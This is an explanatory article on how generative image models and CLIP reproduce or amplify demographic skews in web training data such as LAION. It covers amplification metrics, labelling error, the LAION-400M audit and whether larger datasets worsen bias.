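# Bias amplification and interacting biases in large generative models

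## What does it mean for a generative model to amplify a bias?

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of texts or images and then produces new ones. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture, and language models turn it into more text. The collections come mostly from the web, which shows some kinds of people more often than others, and often in particular roles. If three quarters of the engineers in a collection of pictures are men, a model trained on it will probably draw mostly men when someone asks for an engineer. Researchers speak of bias amplification when the model exaggerates the imbalance in its collection, for example by drawing men nine times out of ten.

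Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of one) that came next in a real text. Given a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token, usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Most of the evidence about amplification concerns images, and most of the generators studied are diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two processes. One gradually turns training images into random noise, and the other, which the model learns, turns noise back into images. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The prompt enters as a list of numbers, and a setting called the guidance scale, written w, controls how strongly the prompt steers the result. Different starting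 noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so the share of women among a model's pictures of engineers can only be measured over many pictures.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion use part of CLIP to turn the prompt into numbers. CLIP is a model that places images and texts in one space so that software can measure their similarity. Researchers who study bias in generative models also use CLIP to assign gender labels, by comparing an image of a face with the phrases "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and taking the closer phrase as the label.

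Those early versions learned from LAION, a family of public datasets of web images with captions. LAION-400M holds 400 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION-2B-en, the English part of the later LAION-5B, holds about 2.3 billion. The datasets consist of links, some of which stop working over time, so later copies can be incomplete. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy from September 2022 that recovered 90.7% of the original. Much of the research concerns this one family of models and data because many commercial developers keep their training data private.

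### Compared with what?

A skew is an unequal share of groups or attributes in a set of items, such as 25% women among images of engineers. A bias is a systematic departure of a model's outputs from a stated reference distribution. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, express it as how often an attribute appears minus how often it should appear according to the reference.

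Researchers compare a model's outputs with three references. The first is the training data, to check whether the model has changed the proportions it learned from. The second is real-world statistics, such as the share of women among working nurses. The third is equal shares, under which every group should appear equally often regardless of the training data or real-world statistics.

Whether a model amplifies a bias depends on what its outputs are compared with. Suppose 30% of the bakers a model draws are women, while women are 40% of the bakers in its training images and 20% of the bakers in its users' country. Compared with the training data, the model has amplified a skew towards men from 60–40 to 70–30. Compared with the workforce, which is 80% men, it has de-amplified the skew. Compared with equal shares, women are underrepresented by 20 percentage points, though "amplification" is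 an odd word for this because a 50–50 reference has no skew to amplify.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, ran this test on a real language model, FitBERT, which fills in blanks in sentences. They recorded which pronouns it paired with which occupations and scored the same outputs against several references, where a positive score means amplification. The score was 0.137 against an equal split of "he" and "she", 0.037 against word counts from English Wikipedia, which is part of the training text, and about −0.125 against US labour statistics. The model still leaned toward "he" overall, which raised the skew in some occupations and lowered it in others.

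What needs fixing also depends on the choice of reference. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) argue in *How I Met Your Bias* that a gap between outputs and real-world statistics doesn't show whether the model exaggerated a skew or copied it from its data. The remedy for a copied skew is to change the data, whereas an exaggerated one calls for changes to training or sampling. The training data is therefore the default reference, and "amplification" without a qualifier means amplification relative to it.

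Real-world references bring problems too, because researchers must decide which jobs and which population to compare against. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared pictures of 20 occupations with US labour statistics and had to choose which jobs count as "cleaner". Janitors are about 29% women and maids and housekeepers about 89%, so they used a weighted average of 46%. For "scientist" they used 48%, which blends physicists (about 20%) with psychologists (about 75%). In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo strayed furthest from the US census of the three generators they compared, but they note that its output, which includes many Asian faces, is closer to the world population.

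Mucher and colleagues decline to define an unbiased generator, calling it a normative question. For example, about 5% of US lawyers are Black, and no measurement can settle whether generated pictures of lawyers should match that figure. The choice of reference still affects the measured bias. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) uses equal shares by default, and replacing them with the make-up of 48 Google Images pictures of computer programmers could change the scores substantially.

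### Putting a number on it

For two groups, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, use this measure:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage in the training images. Each term of the formula measures the distance from an even split of 50%. In the study of Stable Diffusion, women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of the engineers in the generated images. The distances are 40 percentage points for the generated images and 25 for the training images, so A, the difference between them, is 15 percentage points.

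| Women in training images (T) | Women in outputs (G) | A | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 40 − 25 = 15 | amplification, toward men |
| 80% | 90% | 40 − 30 = 10 | amplification, toward women |
| 25% | 35% | 15 − 25 = −10 | de-amplification |
| 25% | 75% | 25 − 25 = 0 | the skew has reversed |

The bottom row shows a defect in A, which is zero when a model flips a split, even though the model has changed a great deal. Seshadri and colleagues leave such occupations out of their averages. Gupta and Brown instead subtract the percentage of women in the workforce from the percentage in the outputs, which can give a very different result from A. For example, 92% of US hair stylists are women, but only 31% of the hair stylists that SDXL (a version of Stable Diffusion) drew were women. The subtraction gives −61 points, one of the largest "amplification gaps" in Gupta and Brown's study.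 With the workforce figure in place of T, the formula for A gives 19 − 42 = −23, a de-amplification. Neither "amplification" nor "de-amplification" fits, because the model replaced one skew with the opposite one.

Percentage points also understate changes near the extremes. If women make up 4% of a dataset, amplification can lower their share by at most four points. A drop to 2% is only two points, but it makes women half as common. Odds, the share of one group divided by the share of the other, show such changes better. The odds of a woman fall from 1:24 to 1:49 in this example, and from 1:3 to 1:9 for the engineers.

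*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) explains that a score of zero means only that the model is exactly as biased as its data. A model with that score can therefore still be unfair.

### Where the term comes from

The idea predates today's image generators. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, traces the term "bias amplification" to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied programs that recognise what is happening in photographs. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but only 16% of the cooks in the program's labels for other photographs.

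For an activity o and a group g, Zhao and colleagues defined a bias score:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of times group g appears doing o, and the sum runs over all groups. To measure amplification, they subtracted the training-set score from the prediction score for every pair in which the group held more than an even share in training, then averaged the differences. The average was 0.050, or five percentage points, across 212 activities. It was 0.072 for activities with a training split more skewed than 70–30.

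Wang and Russakovsky re-examined this metric and found three flaws. One is that it tracks only groups with more than an even share, so with three or more groups it can miss a model that further reduces the share of one of the others.

The metric also ignores base rates. In COCO, one of the image datasets from the 2017 study, men outnumber women by about 2.5 to 1. Men are 56% of the people in pictures with ovens, so the metric counts ovens as associated with men. But 56% is well below men's share of the whole dataset, so ovens are in fact associated with women. The model then cut men's share by a further 10 points, which strengthened the stereotype, but the metric scored this as a reduction in bias.

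Finally, the metric does not distinguish predicting a keyboard because a picture shows a man from predicting a man because it shows a keyboard. The second kind of error caused men's share of keyboard pictures to rise from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions.

Their directional measure first checks whether a group a and a task t occur together more often than chance would produce, that is, whether P(a, t) > P(a)P(t). It then takes one of two differences, where a hat marks the model's prediction:

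- from group to task: Δ = P(t̂ | a) − P(t | a)
- from task to group: Δ = P(â | t) − P(a | t)

A change counts as positive if it strengthens the existing association and negative if it weakens it, and the score is the average over all pairs. Wang and Russakovsky also found that the original average for COCO fell from 0.040 to 0.001 when they adjusted the program's threshold so that it predicted men about as often as men occurred. Much of that amplification therefore came from predicting "man" too often overall.

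For occupation prompts, only the second direction matters, since the prompt fixes the occupation and the model supplies the gender. But A still has the base-rate flaw, because its midpoint is 50% regardless of the dataset's overall gender balance. If women are 30% of all the people in a dataset, an occupation with 40% women has a higher share of women than the dataset as a whole, but A still counts it as skewed toward men.

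### Why amplification is a puzzle

Amplification is simple to explain in a classifier, a program that assigns labels. Zhao and colleagues point out that a classifier trained only for accuracy on unbalanced data can learn to give the majority answer every time. If two thirds of cooks are women, "woman" is the best guess when the picture is unclear, so a program that always makes the best guess will label every cook in an unclear picture a woman.

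Training pushes a generative model toward the distribution of its data, and the model produces images by sampling at random from what it has learned rather than by guessing. If a quarter of the engineers in the data are women, a model that copied the data perfectly would show women in a quarter of its images of engineers. An account of bias amplification has to explain why a model would show fewer.

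In simple conditions, generators come close to copying the attribute frequencies in their training data. Zhang and colleagues trained image models on celebrity faces and on clothes, without prompts or guidance, and compared how often each attribute appeared in the data and in 10,000 generated images. On faces, the average shift in either direction fell to 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses. Both datasets were narrow, so the result may not hold for a model trained on the whole web. Still, it suggests that larger gaps may come from what this experiment left out, especially prompts and guidance, or from how people measure them.

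### Labels from appearance

G and T both count perceived gender, a label that an observer assigns from appearance. Self-reported gender is not available, because a generated face belongs to no real person and the people in training photographs were not asked. Counts of race work the same way. The observer is usually another model, and it usually assigns one of two genders and one of a handful of racial categories, which leaves non-binary people out of the count.

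Girrbach and colleagues had three vision-language models label samples from LAION-400M, kept only the cases where all three agreed, and trained classifiers on those to label nearly 200 million detected people. They then compared the labels with human judgements on 648 images. The gender classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the body was mostly hidden. Race was much harder to label. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance), was 0.638 between the human annotators and the classifier, and only 0.654 between the two annotators.

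Mucher and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label generated portraits and found agreement of 0.715 between people and the model, compared with 0.786 between people. A related statistic fell to 0.463 for the Hispanic category alone. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two annotators disagreed with each other about race roughly as often as either disagreed with the best classifier. A better classifier would not remove this disagreement, because observers do not share one standard for it to match.

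The choice of classifier also matters. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on 1,832 faces generated from prompts that specified the race and gender of everyone in the picture. FairFace and CLIP matched the prompt on race 95–96% of the time and on gender more than 99% of the time. DeepFace, which Gupta and Brown used, matched on race 88% of the time and on gender 93%. These figures may overstate the classifiers' accuracy on other images, since a face generated from a prompt for a "Black woman" is probably easier to label than one from a prompt that leaves race and gender open.

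Even small error rates distort a share. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, paid people to label Stable Diffusion portraits by hand. For one neutral prompt the true share of women was 18.6%, and CLIP, with an average accuracy of 98.7%, put it at 20.3%. If p is the true share of women, a the accuracy on women and b the accuracy on men, the expected reading is:

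measured share = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

When most faces are men, even a few mislabelled men add noticeably to the count of women.

If the classifier has the same error rates on training and generated images, the formula implies that the measured gap between them is the true gap times (a + b − 1). At 93% accuracy for both genders, that factor is 0.86, and the engineers' 15-point gap would be measured as 12.9 points. Equal error rates therefore shrink the measured amplification but can't create it. Error rates that differ between the two sets are worse, because they can create a gap where none exists. If a classifier is perfect on photographs and 93% accurate on generated faces, a model that exactly copied a 10% share of women would seem to have raised it to 15.6%. Gupta and Brown acknowledge that DeepFace learned mostly from real photographs, and they checked it on 50 images, agreeing with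 one reviewer on 48. Comparisons with a workforce always have this problem, because labour statistics come from surveys and only the generated images pass through a classifier.

Attributes that lie on a spectrum, such as "young", are the least reliable. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the average shift for these attributes never fell below 3.25 points on faces, compared with 0.71 for clear-cut attributes. Many faces are close to the line between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in how a model renders skin or hair can move many of them across it.

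## What skews does a web-scale dataset contain, and how much of them reaches the model?

Checking whether a model has amplified a skew in its training data requires counting who appears in the data. This is hard for LAION-400M because it has no labels for the people in its pictures, and many captions don't mention them. Earlier researchers counted parts of the LAION datasets, such as the pictures for a list of occupations, or searched only the captions. Girrbach and colleagues labelled every person they could detect in LAION-400M, then tested how well the counts predict gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

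### Labelling 200 million people

They started with YOLO11, which finds objects in pictures and draws a box around each one. They set it to accept uncertain detections, because later steps could discard a box with nobody in it but couldn't recover a person the program had missed. This gave about 277 million boxes. They then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, since automatic gender labels stop agreeing reliably with human ones below that size. That left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures. On two other datasets with human-checked boxes, the program found at least 95% of the people. It did slightly better on men and White people in one dataset and on women and darker-skinned people in the other.

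For gender, three vision-language models (models that answer questions about pictures) each labelled the same 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. All three agreed on about 73% of them. From the agreed cases the researchers built a set of 100,000 boxes, 25,000 per label, though "mixed" was so rare that they accepted two votes out of three for about a quarter of that group. They trained a classifier on most of this set, and it gave the agreed label for 97.2% of the boxes they had held back for testing.

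Race needed an extra step because a random sample would contain too few people from the smaller groups. The researchers searched the captions for country names and for terms such as "Hispanic" or "Persian", and took a million boxes for each of seven categories. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it the category that its caption indicated. For example, all three had to label a picture found through the word "India" as South Asian. A third of the boxes retrieved for the Black category met this condition, but only 2.7% of those for the Latino category did. The classifier they trained on the boxes they kept labeled 87% of its test pictures correctly.

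Those accuracy figures are probably too high for an average web picture, because the test pictures were mostly ones on which the labelling models had already agreed. The comparison with human annotators in the previous section is a better guide, and in it race labels agreed with the annotators much less than gender labels did. The race classifier also marks White people as "unclear" more often than it does people from other groups, so the true White share of the dataset is probably higher than measured.

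### Who appears, and beside which words

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, a mild skew of about 1.2 to 1. In most of the rest, the person's gender is unclear. White people appear in about 28% of all boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no racial label. CC12M, a separate dataset of 12 million web pictures, has a similar make-up.

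Only 17% of the pictures with people in them show both men and women. A caption describes the whole picture, so when a picture shows only one gender, a model can learn to associate every word in the caption with that gender.

The skews beside particular words are much larger than the overall one. Girrbach and colleagues took 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest", collected every picture whose caption contained one, and set aside those in which gender or race was unclear or mixed. For each group g they then calculated a relative change:

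Δ(g) = (share of g among pictures with crime words) / (share of g in the whole dataset) − 1

A group that makes up 10% of the dataset and 15% of the crime pictures has a Δ of +50%.

| Group | Change beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A relative change can make a small group's shift look larger than it is in absolute terms. If a group were 2% of the dataset, a 206% increase would take it to about 6%, a rise of four percentage points. White people make up more than half of the people with a racial label, so their 22% decrease is about 12 points or more.

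The word list also matches some images that don't show criminals. "Battery" and "poaching" have innocent meanings, and a caption containing "arrest" may belong to a picture of a police officer. The association can still be harmful, because a model trained on the image and its caption learns from the face and the word together, whatever the photographer meant.

Other measures of the captions give partly similar results. Among captions that a standard sentiment tool rated as positive or negative, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. A hate-speech detector, however, gave higher scores to captions for pictures of women. The detector was trained on examples of hatred against women and immigrants, and many of the captions it scored highly were sexual. Whether the captions are worse for men or for women therefore depends on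 the measure used.

The audit also looked at 14 intersectional groups, one for each combination of gender and racial category. A vision-language model wrote a description of every person in the 200 million boxes. The researchers turned each description into a list of numbers and used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break such a list into a few recurring features, to find common themes. They matched the features to a vocabulary of 2,392 topics and scored each pairing of an identity i with a topic t by its pointwise mutual information:

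PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i)P(t)) ]

The score is positive when the group and the topic occur together more often than by chance. Wang and Russakovsky use the same condition in their directional measure.

The highest-scoring topics for Black men included basketball, American football and assault, while those for Black women included poverty, hunger and skin conditions. Topics for Middle Eastern men included firearms and the military, and those for Southeast Asian women included fruit, vegetables and markets. For White women they included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, and for White men, ice hockey, ageing and management. A count by race alone would blend two different stereotypes of Black people, because "assault" is near the top for Black men but absent from the top 20 for Black women, and the reverse is true of "poverty".

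These themes are less solid than the head counts. The classifier learned race partly from pictures retrieved using country names, which builds in some of the links between groups and regions. The model that wrote the descriptions may also have added associations, and Girrbach and colleagues say the two sources are hard to separate. Some topics are plainly artefacts. "Java (programming language)" scored highly for Southeast Asian people because of the island, and "curling", near the top for Black women, probably comes from descriptions of hair.

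### From the dataset to the model

Girrbach and colleagues compared data and model one word at a time to see how much of this reaches a model. They used two published lists of social categories. The larger has 3,488 entries, mostly roles such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and the smaller has 405 words, many of them adjectives. They dropped words that appeared in fewer than 100 captions, which left 2,261 categories from the larger list and 356 from the smaller.

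For each category, they found the captions containing the word, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the percentage that showed women. This percentage is T from the previous section.

CLIP doesn't draw anything, so its bias has to come from the similarities it computes. For a category c, a set F of pictures of women and a set M of pictures of men, the measure is:

d(c) = [ mean similarity of c to F − mean similarity of c to M ] / standard deviation of the similarities to all the pictures

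A positive d means CLIP places the word closer to pictures of women. The researchers repeated the test with three sets of pictures: one from LAION-400M, one from another web dataset and one of artificial faces.

For Stable Diffusion, they could count outputs directly. They prompted versions 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a ...", filling in the category, and kept pictures that showed exactly one person with a clear gender label. For each category, they stopped after keeping 100 pictures or making 500 attempts. G is the percentage of women among the pictures they kept.

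Bias in the models closely tracked bias in the data. With the larger word list, a linear fit on data bias explained between 57% and 71% of the variance in CLIP's bias, with the highest figure for LAION-400M images. It explained 64% in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4. The pattern also appeared across 12 CLIP models, though it was weaker for the smaller word list, perhaps because adjectives often describe things other than people.

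Experiments that change the data are better evidence that the data causes bias than a correlation across words. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs, some with the original data and some after removing the correlation between gender and occupation. Models trained on the balanced data still linked occupations to gender, but less strongly. The strength of the link also changed gradually with the proportion of training spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. This is what one would expect if the models were learning the association from the data.

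Comparisons of existing models show that the data matter a great deal. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly 131 CLIP models associated different groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of training dataset predicted the results best, and network design made little difference. The effect extends beyond demographics. According to *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), a vision-language model built on CLIP tended to answer "yes" to questions about two concepts that often appear together in captions, even when the right answer was "no".

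### Correlation is not amplification

The "64% of the variance" figure is R-squared, the share of variance that a line explains. Here it measures how well the data predict which categories lean further toward women or men than others. With one predictor, R-squared is the square of the correlation, so Stable Diffusion's correlation of 0.80 gives 0.64. R-squared doesn't measure the size of the model's bias, so the figure doesn't mean that 64% of the bias came from the data and the model added the other 36%.

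A straight line perfectly fits the outputs of the four invented models below for shares that aren't close to 0% or 100%, so all four have an R-squared of 1.

| Rule for the share of women in outputs | Output if T = 30% | Output if T = 60% | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = T | 30% | 60% | copies the data |
| G = 50 + 1.5(T − 50) | 20% | 65% | amplifies every skew |
| G = 50 + 0.5(T − 50) | 40% | 55% | de-amplifies every skew |
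| G = T − 15 | 15% | 45% | moves every category toward men |

These models differ in the slope and height of the line, neither of which affects R-squared. A slope above 1 widens the differences between categories, and a line that is too low shifts every category toward men.

Even the slope would not show whether CLIP amplifies the bias in its data, because the two biases are measured in different units. The data bias is a difference in how often words occur with men and women, while the model bias is measured in standard deviations of similarity. There is no rule for how many standard deviations would match a given difference in frequency. The CLIP result shows that the model's bias follows the data, but not whether the model amplifies it.

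Stable Diffusion is different, because T and G are both percentages. Girrbach and colleagues think the relation between them is an S-shaped curve that pushes the model's outputs toward the extremes, which would be amplification. Suppose a model squared the odds in its data. A category with 25% women has odds of 1 to 3, and squaring makes them 1 to 9, or 10% women. A category at 50% would stay there. If categories were spread evenly from 0% to 100% women, a straight line fitted to this curve would still have an R-squared of about 0.97. A good linear fit is therefore no evidence against even strong amplification.

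The real relation is messier than that curve, because many categories with mostly women in the data still produced mostly men. In CLIP, categories that appear about equally with women and men also tend to be closer to pictures of men. Both findings fit a general lean toward men on top of the word-by-word pattern, and the surplus of men in the dataset may partly explain that lean. The lean also appears beyond these two old versions of Stable Diffusion. Gupta and Brown counted 76.4% men in 8,000 pictures of workers from four generations of the model.

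Crime words show the opposite problem. When Girrbach and colleagues analyzed 59 of them separately, nearly all leaned toward men in both the dataset and CLIP, but the correlation between the two was low. They attribute this to the small number of words. Another likely reason is that nearly all the words lean the same way, which leaves little variation for a fitted line to explain.

### Where the rest may come from

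Some of the unexplained variance probably comes from measurement. For CLIP, R-squared changed by 14 points depending on which pictures the researchers used to probe the same model. For Stable Diffusion, a percentage based on 100 pictures has a standard error of up to five points. The Stable Diffusion models were also trained on subsets of LAION-5B, so the audit used LAION-400M as a stand-in for their training data. The prompts were shorter than the captions in that training data.

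Replacing the straight line with a cubic curve raised R-squared by only one to three points, and more flexible curves added almost nothing. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that better measures of the data are more promising than better curves, and they suggest measuring indirect co-occurrence.

A word can become associated with men or women through other things it appears with, as well as by appearing beside them directly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of male and female pilots. Pilots sit in cockpits, cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data, so CLIP might still associate pilots with men. Counting the men and women beside the word "pilot" would not show why.

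In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in a small experiment that balancing data for one factor can still leave a network misled by another. They trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, and added coloured noise to the top of each picture so that the colour gave a strong hint about the answer. After they balanced the data so that colour and answer were unrelated, the network was 88% accurate on pictures without the hint, and 84% accurate on its worst group. In another version, they also added a green cross whose position was related to the answer, but still balanced only the colour. Accuracy was then 65% overall and 56% on the worst group.

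It is less clear whether this happens on a large scale in CLIP. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested it by also breaking the links between gender and things that may connect it indirectly to occupation, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced CLIP's general preference for "man" over "woman" on pictures with no clue to gender. But the link between gender and occupation became stronger than with simple balancing, the opposite of what we would expect from the pilot example. They attribute this to the extra requirements competing with the original one, since the method could not satisfy all of them at once. If so, we can learn little from the test about how much indirect co-occurrence matters. Girrbach and colleagues did not measure this either, but they suggest spreading gender labels through a network of words that occur together and checking whether the predictions improve.

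The rest could come from the training process itself. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that longer training on the same unbalanced data strengthened the link between gender and occupation. They think longer training lets a model reflect the skew in its data more fully rather than exaggerate it.

### Why race gave no clear answer

The transfer results all concern gender. Girrbach and colleagues also tested race but called the outcome inconclusive, because too few of the social categories appeared often enough with people who weren't White. At the dataset's average rates, about 77 of 100 people pictured with a given word would be labeled as a man or woman, but only about seven would be labeled as Black, and chance alone would move that count up or down by two or three. The other non-White groups are even smaller, and race labels contain more errors than gender labels.

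The +206% figure for Middle Eastern people beside crime words applies to the LAION-400M dataset, and the audit could not establish how much of this skew carries over into models. Girrbach and colleagues propose studying race with rebalanced training data, which would require training new models rather than measuring existing ones.

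## Does a larger dataset dilute a skew?

A larger dataset reduces sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and its source, but not systematic skew, an imbalance in the source itself. If 60% of the people in the web's pictures are men, collecting ten times as many of those pictures only brings the share of men in the dataset closer to 60%.

Suppose a source contains 51% men and 49% women. The standard error of a share p, measured on n independent items, is:

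SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, larger than the one-point gap between this split and an even one, so about one sample in four would show more women than men. With a billion items, the standard error is about 0.0016 points, and the same skew is more than 600 standard errors from even.

The evidence for the skew can also be counted in nats. Training penalises a language model by −ln p for each item, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually occurred. The unit of this penalty is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. A model that assumes an even split when the truth is 51–49 pays an extra

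0.51 ln(0.51/0.50) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.50) ≈ 0.0002 nats per item

Over 1,000 items this adds up to 0.2 nats, so the true split makes the data only about 1.2 times as probable as an even split does, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Over a billion items the total is 200,000 nats, which is overwhelming evidence of the skew. But the average penalty is still 0.0002 nats per item, so a model with limited size or training time may have more useful things to learn first.

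Web items aren't independent, and nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en are duplicates, but this hardly matters at such a scale. Even if only 100 million items were independent, the standard error would be 0.005 percentage points.

Size makes more difference for uncommon subjects. A word that appears in one caption in 100,000 has about 4,000 pictures in LAION-400M and 23,000 in LAION-2B-en. If those pictures split 51–49, the skew is just over one standard error from an even split in the smaller dataset and three in the larger. A larger dataset therefore makes small skews learnable. A model that learns and reproduces a 51–49 split has picked up a skew that would have been hard to tell from chance in a smaller dataset, but it has not amplified that skew.

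Something like this seems to happen in CLIP. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the habit of judging people's character from their faces. They found that the size of a model's training dataset predicted how closely the structure of its facial judgements resembled that of people's. They also found these biases in Stable Diffusion models built on CLIP.

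### Hateful captions in two sizes of LAION

The best-known warnings about scale come from comparisons of LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, took 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the two datasets, 3.2 million captions from the smaller and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran them through pysentimiento, a program that gives each text a score from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a threshold, usually 0.5, on at least one of the three:

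HCR = 100 × (captions with any score above 0.5) / (captions checked)

The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. It was higher in the larger dataset at every threshold they tried.

The published rise of "nearly 12%" is relative. The absolute rise was 0.046 percentage points, or about one extra caption in 2,200. The relative rise between the two central estimates is about 15%. Birhane and colleagues chose to be cautious and compared the top of the confidence interval for LAION-400M with the bottom of the interval for LAION-2B-en, which gave their lower figure of 12.26%.

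Filtering by image did not remove all of these captions. LAION scores each image by how likely it is to be unsafe, and among the images that passed the recommended cut-off, 0.24% still had captions that pysentimiento rated as hateful.

The Hate Content Rate depends on one detector, and the team found no research on how well that detector works on different varieties of English. The rate also doesn't measure skew, because it counts unpleasant captions regardless of whom they are about. A rise therefore doesn't show that any group's share of the dataset has changed.

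### Models trained on the two datasets

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether models trained on the larger dataset treat people worse. It compared 14 models from OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP-type models, on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people in the portraits all wear the same grey T-shirt, have a neutral expression, and chose their own race and gender labels. For each portrait, each model picked the closest of eight descriptions: "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

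Several of the 14 models are snapshots from the same training run, and only three designs have a version trained on each dataset. The table gives the percentage of men whose closest label was "criminal", first with LAION-400M and then with LAION-2B-en. ViT-L-14 has nearly three times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as either of the other two.

| Design | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
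|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89.0 → 49.5 | 84.1 → 38.5 | 62.6 → 26.9 | 41.8 → 9.6 |
| ViT-B-32 | 99.5 → 79.6 | 98.1 → 51.0 | 89.3 → 33.3 | 88.9 → 9.6 |
| ViT-L-14 | 12.4 → 77.4 | 1.9 → 71.2 | 8.1 → 61.3 | 0.0 → 28.9 |

The paper's headline increases of 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men are the percentage-point changes in the bottom row, and they come from only one design. In both smaller designs, the rates fell for all four groups of men. They also fell for women, except for White women in ViT-B-16, whose rate rose from 13% to 21%.

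The reversal got less attention than the rise. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, tested only ViT-L-14. The Mozilla Foundation's press release for the 2024 paper, *New research scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024), presented the link between larger datasets and "criminal" labels as a general rule.

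A change in how often a model uses a label is also different from a change in skew. White men's rate in ViT-L-14 rose by 53 points, so much of the increase was a general shift toward "criminal". The gap between Black and White men also widened, from about 4 points to 16. In ViT-B-32 it widened much more, from about 10 points to 46, even though the model labeled fewer men in both groups as criminals. Whether the larger dataset improved ViT-B-32 or made it much worse therefore depends on whether one measures the rates or the gap.

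Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the models are brittle, and that different labels, sentence templates or designs could flip the result. Another audit, *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025), supports this. It tested OpenCLIP models of the ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 designs, also trained on the two LAION datasets, but used different photographs and word lists. The large rise in "criminal" labels did not appear in the larger model, ViT-L/14. When trained on the larger dataset, it assigned crime labels to 3% of the portraits in one photograph collection, the same as when trained on the smaller dataset, and to 7% in the other, down from 8%.

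Their main measure is Max Skew, the relative gap between two groups' rates. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the skew is (12 − 8)/8, or 0.5. They calculated it by gender and by race, for crime labels and for two sets of character traits, roughly warmth and assertiveness. For race, they averaged it over all pairs of groups.

In Al Sahili and colleagues' results table for OpenCLIP, skew rose with the larger dataset in 14 comparisons and fell in 10, across two designs, two photograph collections and six measures. They write, however, that every bias measure got worse. The clearest rise was in racial skew on crime labels in the larger design, from 2.76 to 4.02 in one collection and from 2.18 to 4.64 in the other. Gender skew on the same labels rose from 2.18 to 2.65 in the first collection but fell from 3.10 to 1.24 in the second.

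Changing the source of the data often made a bigger difference than changing the amount. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million pairs that it has not released. In the larger design, CLIP's gender skew on crime labels was 0.23 and 0.20 in the two collections, compared with 2.18 and 3.10 for the model trained on LAION-400M. CLIP's racial skew was worse than that model's in one collection and better in the other. Ghate and colleagues' comparison of 131 CLIP models also suggested that the source of the data matters more than the amount.

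### Why these comparisons don't isolate size

LAION-2B-en is five or six times the size of LAION-400M, and it was also filtered less strictly. The LAION team kept a pair only if the CLIP similarity score for the picture and caption met a cut-off, which they lowered from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues suggest the lower cut-off as one possible reason for the extra hateful captions. Another is that the larger crawl may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of the web.

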